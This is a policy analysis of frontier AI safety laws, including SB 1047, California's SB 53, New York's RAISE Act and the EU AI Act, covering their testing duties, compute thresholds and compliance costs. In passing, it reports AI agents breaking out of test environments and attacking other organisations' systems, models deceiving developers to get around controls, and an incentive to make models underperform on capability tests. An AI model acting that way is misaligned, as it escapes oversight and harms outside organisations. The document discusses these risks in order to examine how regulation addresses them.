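OpenAI (2024) wrote its letter on 21 August, after Wiener had softened the bill. It argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that separate state laws would slow innovation. It also predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California, but it did not object to any particular test.

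Wiener had already told Lofgren that, apart from the ban on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law since computers used floppy disks. His bill also would not have applied where federal law preempted it. OpenAI could therefore have supported both the bill and a later federal law to replace it, although it would have had to comply with California's rules in the meantime. Its concern about differing state laws was reasonable, and three states now have separate but similar laws on frontier models.

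In Fortune (2024), Wiener called the threat to leave California a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any company that served Californians, wherever its headquarters were. He had made the same point to the investors in July, and Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text contained no such link to California. The final bill's definition of a developer doesn't mention the state, so a court might have had to settle the question.

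Companies can also stay where they are and withhold a product. Lofgren pointed out that Meta had recently decided not to release advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. This is better evidence than predictions that companies will move their headquarters, since it shows a large developer giving up a market, at least for a while, to avoid regulation. But California is harder to abandon, because many of these companies are based there as well as selling there.

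### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic told Wiener in July 2024 that it could not support the bill without amendments to reduce "rigid, ambiguous, or burdensome rules". In August, Wiener narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a catastrophe, a power Anthropic had objected to, and dropped a planned state division to oversee developers. By the time of the veto, Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported the bill, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Microsoft took no position.

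Anthropic was already testing its models and had published a safety framework. It changed its mind about the bill when Wiener changed the enforcement provisions, which suggests that the tests were never its main objection. The audits do not seem to have been decisive either. The June version required an auditor's certificate before release from 2028. The final bill dropped that condition but required yearly audits from 2026, and Anthropic changed its mind anyway.

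### The veto

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for his veto. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored how people used a model, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

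The first reason supports a broader law, but extending the duties to small models would have imposed those duties on the start-ups that other opponents wanted to protect. The second reason makes sense for dangers that depend on the setting, such as errors in medical advice. It applies less well to biological weapons, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know which customer will misuse it.

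Newsom wrote that California must adopt safety protocols and could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not argue that voluntary promises were enough. By contrast, the technology trade groups that had asked for a veto dismissed the harms as "theoretical", in a letter published by NetChoice (2024), because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. Newsom also rejected the view that states have no role in matters affecting national security, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act.

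Wiener complained that Governor Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". A year later Newsom signed a narrower successor, SB 53.

### Can a duty change nothing and still protect people?

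Supporters of SB 1047 said that it would make the public safer and would burden the companies little, because they already did the work. Taken strictly, these claims conflict. A law can make the public safer only if it leads at least one developer to do something it would not otherwise have done, and that will usually place some burden on the developer.

The bill's opponents had a similar difficulty. OpenAI wrote that the White House commitments had "reinforced our existing practices", and warned in the same letter that the bill would drive talent away. Both statements can be true only if the bill's burden came from something other than the tests, such as liability or state supervision.

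A law can also cost money without protecting anyone. Andreessen Horowitz expected lawyers to tell companies to list every imaginable risk in their statements to the state, which would make the statements longer and less informative. Its letter concerned a version of the bill under which officers could be prosecuted for perjury. The legislature later dropped that provision, but companies that fear lawsuits often write defensively anyway. To justify the cost, supporters have to identify a benefit beyond the paperwork, and they have offered three.

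A legal duty has the most effect on the developers that test least. Suppose that, without a law, three developers would test each new model for eight weeks, five weeks and one week, and a law then requires at least four. The first two change nothing and can truthfully say that the law only formalises what they do. The third must add three weeks, which provide all of the law's immediate protection. That protection disappears if the third developer falls below the threshold for being covered by the law. A legal duty also applies to companies that never signed a pledge.

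**A duty prevents backsliding.** A law can cost a careful company very little today and still deny it the savings from cutting its testing later. Wiener warned that commitments "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures". If a company has a 10% chance each year of deciding to cut its testing, the chance that it does so within five years is 41%. This concern has become more concrete since 2024, as several leading developers have weakened their promises to pause.

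Competition can make careful developers cut their testing even when they would all prefer to keep it. Suppose that thorough testing costs each of two developers $20 million. If only one skips it, that developer launches first and takes $50 million in sales from the other. Each developer that skips testing also exposes both to an expected loss of $20 million, because an accident with one model would damage trust in the whole industry. The table shows the result for each developer, in millions of dollars.

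| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A −20, B −20 | A −90, B +30 |
| **A skips** | A +30, B −90 | A −40, B −40 |

Company A does better by skipping the tests whatever company B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip them and lose $40 million each. A law requiring both to test reduces the loss to $20 million each. The law changes what both companies do, and both end up better off even though each pays for tests it would not otherwise have run. This is the argument for a level playing field, and it explains how a company could sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone.

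A company will test without a law if customers value careful testing enough, or if it expects to bear most of the cost of an accident itself. The argument is weaker in those cases. OpenAI held back a finished model in September 2026 although no law required it to. The argument is also weaker when an important competitor is outside the law's reach, and Andreessen Horowitz had warned that Chinese developers were catching up quickly.

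State laws do not seem to have ended the competitive pressure. In 2026 Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws called on the leading companies to agree to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with independent verification (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*). They sought an agreement because their own laws do not set a common pace for development.

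**A legal duty lets outsiders check.** For weeks after xAI released Grok 4 in 2025, nobody outside the company could confirm that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. SB 1047 would have required covered developers to keep their test results and show their auditors any unedited material the audit needed. Such checks have some value even if they never change how a company tests, because without them outsiders can hardly tell a company that tests thoroughly from one that only says it does. The checks would also have been a new expense for every covered developer, including the most careful, and none had promised in 2023 to pay for them.

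## What do the laws in force require?

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, has applied since 1 January 2026. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a lighter touch, with requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. It has no outside audits, no shutdown rule and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match SB 53 closely, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act goes further and, since August 2025, has directly required developers to test their most powerful models.

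### California: a published framework

SB 53 never directly orders a developer to test a model. A large developer has to publish a safety framework and keep to it. The State of California lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, and five of them bear directly on testing. The company must describe how it:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them;
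- applies safeguards in response to the results;
- reviews the results and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- manages risks from its own internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's controls.

A company could hardly describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities without doing some kind of assessment, so in practice the law requires testing. But the company decides which tests to run, how many people take part and what counts as a bad result.

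Suppose a developer commits in its framework to running an uplift trial with 100 people before every major release. If it skips the trial, it has failed to comply with its framework, and the attorney general can sue. If it also tells the public that it ran the trial, it has broken a separate rule against materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

The framework has to address only "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The 2023 White House commitments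 also covered bias and discrimination, so a company that stopped testing for those would break its commitment without violating SB 53.

### What "codifying" the promises means

The campaign groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. Supporters' claim that the law codifies voluntary commitments is more accurate than it was for SB 1047. The two main duties, to publish a framework and a report with each new model, correspond to promises that most of the large developers had made at Seoul and the White House. The law also leaves the framework's content largely to the company, as the Seoul text did.

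The largest change is that SB 53 sets a deadline, which the White House text did not. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new frontier model. Under this rule, Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's on Grok 4 would both be violations if the models were above the law's computation threshold. Google's explanation that its release was "experimental" would probably not excuse the delay, because the public could already use the model.

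SB 53 also handles secrecy better than the 2023 promises did. It lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Several duties were not among the White House promises. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also give staff who work on critical risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and no frontier developer may punish such staff for warning the authorities.

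All frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law sets a high bar for what counts as one. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in by an AI agent that injures nobody may therefore go unreported unless it fits the fourth kind.

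The state can recover at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about $1 million every 12 minutes. The penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

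### Proposals to strengthen California's law

SB 53 gives no official the power to block a release. In September 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems, Governor Newsom asked state agencies whether the law should require a "kill switch", on-site auditors and outside checks on companies' safety filings.

The agencies published their recommendations in November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards, and that developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Officials might also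 assign auditors to companies, which now choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so they can keep working with them.

These changes would add a duty to test models against standards that the developer did not write. They would also let the state halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The developer could challenge the order in court afterwards. But the recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and its members cannot introduce new bills until 7 December.

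California has passed two laws that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Governor Newsom ordered officials to publish criteria for the assessors by 1 May 2027 and to finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. California may therefore have approved auditors before it has a law requiring frontier developers to hire them.

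### New York: nearly the same law, with an office to run it

The New York legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047 and prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators. On 27 March 2026, she signed the amendment that made those changes, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

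The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the whole text with one that copies much of SB 53 word for word. The new text drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and private citizens cannot sue under the act. The amendment also moved the starting date from 90 days after signing to 1 January 2027.

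New York's testing duty differs from California's by a few words. New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York's wording would make it somewhat easier to challenge a vague framework, though the developer would still choose its own tests.

New York's law differs more from California's in how it is administered. New York has created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and the office can write rules, including rules that require companies to report or publish more about safety. The office must also agree to any alternative timetable for a developer's reports on internal use, whereas in California the developer sets that timetable itself. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

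A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the office and paying its share of the office's costs. The basic statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The office has no power to refuse it on the grounds that a model did badly in a safety test, so the requirement is not a safety licence. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the costs.

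Illinois requires yearly independent audits, which California and New York do not. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes the audit requirement as the first in any state. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and, on the day the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, published a governance framework designed to fit all three states' laws.

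### The European Union: a duty to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, which is much the same as red-teaming. A developer that ran no tests would break the law, whatever it had promised in its own documents. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack.

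The Act leaves the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The testing duty still applies to Meta, which must show the Commission by other means that it complies.

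Under the safety chapter, companies assess every covered model for four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and they go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Each company sets its own limit, as under the Seoul promise not to deploy, but it has to justify that limit to a regulator, the Commission's AI Office, which can question it.

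The code also requires companies to have independent external evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. A company may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The second exception is practical, because few organisations can do this work, but it could weaken the rule a good deal if the shortage lasts.

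A signatory gives the AI Office a full report on its tests and safeguards by the time it releases the model. If it is acting in good faith, it may submit an interim report and take up to 15 more working days to finish the full one. Companies publish summaries only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so some test results may be seen only by the company and the AI Office. In California, by contrast, companies publish a summary, but no official routinely reads the full results.

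Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, but the Commission can demand access to it, run its own evaluation, and require the company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion, roughly a thousand times California's maximum fine for one violation.

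The Commission gained these enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the AI Act mainly concerned high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and did not postpone the duty to test frontier models.

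The AI Act applies to any developer that offers its model in the EU, so the American companies already have a legal duty to test the models they offer there. If Congress imposed a similar duty, the companies would have to run few new tests on those models, but they would have to deal with another regulator.

### The laws beside the promises

The table gives the main answers for each set of rules. "Code" means the EU's code of practice.

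| | White House promises, 2023 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer test? | Yes, for major releases | Only as its own framework provides | Only as its own framework provides | Yes |
| Must an outsider take part? | Yes, to an unstated extent | No, but the company must disclose the extent | No, but the company must disclose the extent | Under the code, yes, with two exceptions |
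| Must results come out before release? | Public report, no deadline | Public summary by the time of release | Public summary by the time of release | Under the code, full report to the regulator, usually by release |
| Can the government stop a release? | No | No | Not because of test results | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Largest penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

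In the first two rows, the White House promises require more than either state law. A company that signed them could stop using outside testers, say so in its framework and next report, and still comply with SB 53, even though it would be breaking its 2023 promise. This weakens the objection that SB 53 imposes new tests on the companies that signed. It also weakens the claim that SB 53 made their promises binding, since the law left out the promise to use outside testers and turned the promise to test into a duty to follow a plan the company writes itself.

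### Who is covered?

California and New York both impose their heaviest duties only on a company that has a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to train one, and has more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The revenue of any larger group the company belongs to counts toward that total. A company that meets the computation threshold but not the revenue threshold has only the lighter duties, and one that doesn't meet the computation threshold has no duties under either law, whatever its revenue.

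Mondaq reported in 2026 that only a handful of models had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. However, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. Many used far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

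SB 53 may still cover those models, because it counts the operations used in every stage of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast amount of text. In later stages, including reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and the developer rewards good results. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, each stage is below the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above it.

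Kaplan's figure is for training as a whole, and elsewhere in his post he calls reinforcement learning the second stage of training, which suggests he counted roughly what the law counts. If he meant pretraining alone, some of the models might cross the law's threshold once the developer included the rest of their training.

Computation is harder to classify when a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Suppose the large model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the small one took 2 × 10^25. The small model may have gained many of the large one's abilities, but SB 53 doesn't explicitly add any of the large model's computation to the small model's total. The EU's rules count the computation used to generate the synthetic training data, but not the computation used to train the large model.

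### When frontier models fall below the line

A company's duties under SB 53 depend on whether it has trained any model using more than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic has trained even one, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a framework and follow it for that model. It does not have to publish transparency reports for its models below the threshold, however capable they are, and the law only encourages developers to report critical incidents involving such models. Protection for staff who raise concerns is broader, covering dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds.

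If a company has no model above SB 53's threshold, none of the law's duties apply to it. It could release a model that gives real help with a biological weapon and publish no test results, and still comply with the law. Anthropic publishes long system cards, but it could shorten or drop them for any model below the threshold without violating SB 53.

A fixed compute threshold also covers less as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to reach this year, and better methods cut that requirement by two-thirds each year. Next year a developer could reach the same ability with about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold. The leading companies may use the efficiency gains to train still larger models, so the number of models above the threshold could rise as the analysts expect. But a company behind them could build a model with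 the same dangerous ability and have no legal duty to report on it.

California's legislature foresaw at least part of the problem and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers know roughly how much training computation they will use because they plan it, but outsiders have difficulty verifying the amount. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders who relied on them could have thought the law covered models that it did not.

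Other single measures have problems too. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that companies pace their work partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's version of a general index of ability (137 against 149). A limit based on loss alone would therefore have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Much of o3's advantage in ability comes from reinforcement learning, so California has a good reason to count that stage of training.

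Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including scores on ability tests after training. A law that used such scores would track a model's danger more closely than one that counts operations. But a company would not know whether the law covered its model until it had finished training, and it could have an incentive to make the model score badly.

EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American figure, so a Claude model just below California's threshold would be well above the EU's. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation because of its abilities or number of users, and can change the threshold without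 a new act of the European Parliament. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new threshold, and the legislature would have to pass another law to adopt it.

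## What does a testing duty cost a large developer?

The laws described so far demand different things, so no single figure covers them all. The cost to a developer has the same parts in each case, though, and some of them may be zero:

added cost = required tests it would not have run + documentation + outside audits + delay to release + legal exposure − savings from common rules

The cost of documentation is the time staff spend writing frameworks, filing reports and keeping records. An audit costs the auditor's fee and the time staff spend answering the auditor's questions. Delay costs the company whatever it would have earned by releasing a finished model sooner. The cost of legal exposure is the chance of a fine or lawsuit multiplied by its likely size, plus lawyers' fees for keeping that chance low.

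The savings arise when one document satisfies several authorities, as OpenAI's framework for the three state laws is meant to. The law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that developers who sign the EU's code can show compliance with less administrative work and more legal certainty. These savings are relative to complying with separate rules. A new law that replaced several existing ones might therefore lower developers' total costs, but a law introduced where there were none would not.

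Most of the published estimates cover staff time and little else. They leave out delay and legal exposure, which can be much larger.

### When existing tests count as zero

Suppose a law requires tests that cost $4 million per model. A developer that already runs all of them would spend nothing extra to meet the requirement, while one that already spends $1 million per model on them would have to spend another $3 million.

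Officials and critics in Brussels disagreed about this principle in 2021, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included the price of a quality management system in his estimate of the Act's cost. Such a system is a set of internal procedures for keeping a product up to standard. European Commission staff had left this cost out because most companies that make AI systems already have one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), which helped to write the Commission's cost study, estimated that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. But CEPS (2021) added that a company pays the full amount only if it has no such system.

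Counting existing tests as zero is reasonable for Anthropic or OpenAI today, but it can fail in at least four ways.

- The company may not run the tests. Wang and colleagues found no sign that Amazon had tested its models for self-replication, so a law that required this test might have cost Amazon its full price.
- The company may run them in a different form. If a regulator wants records good enough for someone else to repeat a test, the company pays for the records even if it had already done the test.
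- The company may have been about to stop. A law that named Anthropic's DNA design test, which the company plans to retire, would make it go on paying for the test.
- The company may later want to cut its testing to keep up with competitors. The added cost then starts at zero and grows.

The third and fourth cases are hard to measure because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the law. They also have opposite implications for policy, since forcing a company to continue a useless test is pure waste, while keeping it from dropping a useful one is much of what supporters want from a law.

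### Estimates for the American rules

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, produced the best-known estimate of the work needed to comply with New York's RAISE Act. He asked leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. One full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year.

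The models were given an earlier version of the law that takes effect in January 2027. Rinehart published on 11 June 2025, when by his account the bill was still in committee. That version required regular outside audits, five years of detailed testing records and yearly reviews, and it banned the release of unreasonably risky models. He objected to the overlap, since a developer whose model had passed an audit would still have to meet a separate standard of reasonableness. The final law has neither the audits nor the ban, so compliance should take fewer hours, unless the new state office adds many reporting rules.

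The method is also weak. Rinehart asked language models how long compliance would take, but they had no timesheets or invoices from any developer, and he does not appear to have subtracted work that developers already do. In an earlier test of the same method, reported in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), estimates for a single federal reporting rule ranged widely, from 280 hours from ChatGPT and 380 from Grok to 1,140 from Claude. He calls his estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check. He reads the wide range for the RAISE Act as evidence that the law's cost is unpredictable, but the range could just as well come from the method.

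The closest thing to an official American estimate comes from the federal rule in that test. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or own a very large computing cluster, to report to it every quarter. They would have had 30 days to answer its questions about their training plans, security and red-teaming results. The department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, and its notice in the Federal Register (2024) puts their total burden at 5,000 hours a year. That averages 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 each for five.

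The 5,000 hours cover only reporting, because the rule did not require a company to run any test or to wait for an answer before release. The rule was based on the order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Three trade groups, the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company each year. Spread over 333 hours, that would be at least $1,700 an hour, so she must have assumed the work would take much longer.

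Such disagreements are hard to settle because official estimates of paperwork are unreliable. Rinehart cites a review of 200 of them by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. He argues that officials tend to underestimate, but these two errors go in opposite directions, and ChatGPT's estimate for the federal rule was lower than the official one.

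### The EU estimate

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates what a duty on general-purpose models would cost in Europe. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, based its estimate on the European Parliament's draft of the duty, Article 28b, which was stricter than the other versions then under negotiation. It interviewed experts at AI companies and testing organisations, and used prices from industries such as cars and medical devices. It tried to count only what the law would add, so the five testers in its estimate are in addition to the red-teaming staff that each company already had.

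The table shows its figures for two sizes of model, measured by training computation.

| | Model of 10^24 operations | Model of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Extra internal tests | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total added cost | about €824,000 | about €1.4 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €2.0 billion |
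| Added cost as a share of all spending | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The internal figure for the smaller model covers five people for three months at San Francisco salaries. Two of them are research scientists paid €424,906 a year, the highest salary the organisation found for that job at Anthropic. The figure for the larger model covers the same team for a little over five months.

The shares look small partly because The Future Society counts the full price of the chips as a cost of each model trained on them and assumes that the chips are worth nothing afterward. If the developer used the same hardware for three generations of models, the investment per model would be about a third as large, and the added cost of the 10^26 model would rise to about 0.2%. Nobody had trained a model of that size in 2023, so its costs were a projection. The organisation also favoured stricter rules and used the estimate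 to argue for them.

Even so, the estimated cost remains small, at least for the biggest models. The more serious weakness is that the estimate covers the testers' time but not the cost of any delay while the model waits for them. The final Act also differs from the draft. Its code of practice gives no figure for the cost of compliance, and says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*.

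### Where the 17% figure comes from

Some research papers give a far larger figure. Marino and Lane (2026) write in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, but they don't specify which systems. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) applies the 17% to the development costs of "affected AI efforts" and adds that compliance may cost as much as €400,000.

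The 17% figure comes from a study that CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote for the Commission, which published it on 21 April 2021, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. The study accompanied the first proposal for the Act. When the Center for Data Innovation used the Commission's figures to predict costs of more than €10 billion a year, a Commission official replied that the costs apply only to high-risk applications, Tech Monitor reported.

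The €400,000 figure was the Center for Data Innovation's estimate for a small business with one high-risk product. CEPS disputed it because the center had misquoted the underlying numbers. Germany's statistical office later estimated costs of about $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year afterward, also for a high-risk system.

The 2021 study cannot show what it costs to test a frontier model. It came out two years before Parliament drafted Article 28b, and its 17 percent figure was calculated for high-risk products such as hiring software, so it does not apply to a model that costs hundreds of millions of euros. The Future Society put the investment in OpenAI's GPT-4 at €457 million. Seventeen percent of that would be €78 million, whereas the organisation itself estimated about €1 million.

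### What testing itself costs

Developers publish little about their spending on tests. Anthropic released one relevant figure in September 2026, in *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development inside Frontier Labs*. During the week of 13 to 20 July, 6% of the computation it used for AI research and development went to safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The share was 12% where AI agents were directing the work.

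The 6% does not measure the cost of testing. It also includes alignment research, which tries to make models behave as intended, and interpretability, which studies how they work inside. It is a share of research computation only, so it leaves out salaries and outside experts. The figure covers a single week, which may not be typical because testing is concentrated before a release. Anthropic noted that safety research usually needs less computation than training a large model.

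Still, the figure can be used to estimate how large the cost could be. If a developer spends $5 billion a year on research computation, 6% of that goes to safety, and a third of the safety share pays for tests, testing would use $100 million of computation a year. An analyst who forgot to subtract existing tests would then report an added cost about a hundred times larger than the cost of the paperwork.

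Safety tests use electricity, and they also occupy chips that a developer could use for other work. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic says that it divides one pool of computing capacity among research, customers and internal use, and that demand has historically exceeded supply. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this trade-off. In its main scenario, moving one percentage point of a company's computation from capability research to safety delays the end of an 18-month period of development by about three days. The result depends on many assumed inputs, including how quickly research slows as it loses computation, but it shows how a testing duty could delay later models without holding up any particular release.

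The people needed for testing cost less than the computing power. The Future Society assumed that an outside expert costs $3,000 a day. At that rate, an exercise like the one Frontier Design ran for Claude Fable 5.1, with nine participants working for 16 hours, would cost about $54,000 in fees. An uplift trial with 100 people in each of two groups, working for the same time at an assumed $50 an hour, would cost $160,000, not including the graders' pay. A large developer could easily afford several such trials for every major model.

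Outside testing may become more expensive, because some of it is currently done without payment. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access and free use of their models. If a law required every large developer to hire an evaluator, a few qualified organisations would have many more customers, and fees would probably rise.

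### A worked example

This example uses assumed figures, none from a company's accounts, to compare the parts of the cost. In it, a large developer is about to release a model that it expects to add $1 billion a year in revenue.

- **Documentation** takes 2,810 hours, the top of Rinehart's range, at $200 an hour.
- **New tests and the outside audit** cost $700,000 and $450,000, roughly The Future Society's figures for its largest model in dollars.
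- **Legal exposure** is a 1% chance of a $1 million fine, the most that California can charge for one violation.
- **Delay**, where it happens, lasts 30 days.
- **Savings** from common rules are zero.

| Part of the cost | Tests already run, no wait | Tests missing, 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| New tests | $0 | $700,000 |
| Documentation | $562,000 | $562,000 |
| Outside audit | $450,000 | $450,000 |
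| Delay | $0 | $82,200,000 |
| Legal exposure | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,022,000** | **$83,922,000** |

The documentation would cost a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the heaviest American duties, about 0.11% of that revenue. The hourly rate matters less than one might expect. California's official study of a privacy law, which Rinehart discusses, used an average of $56.40, and he quotes a market rate of $395 for contract software engineers. The lower rate applied to the low end of his range of hours gives $60,000, and the higher rate applied to the high end gives $1.1 million.

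Delay accounts for 98% of the total in the second column. If the model earns $1 billion a year, each day of delay costs about $2.7 million, so the documentation costs as much as five hours of delay. A company with $500 million in revenue would probably expect less than $1 billion from a new model. If it expected $100 million a year, a 30-day delay would cost $8.2 million, still almost 15 times the cost of the documentation.

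SecureBio, an outside tester, had access to an OpenAI model for 16 fewer business days than evaluators often need. At $3,000 a day, those extra days would cost $48,000 in fees for each expert. If the launch had to wait for the extra testing, the company would lose about three weeks of sales, or $60 million at the assumed rate.

### Is the cost of delay really that high?

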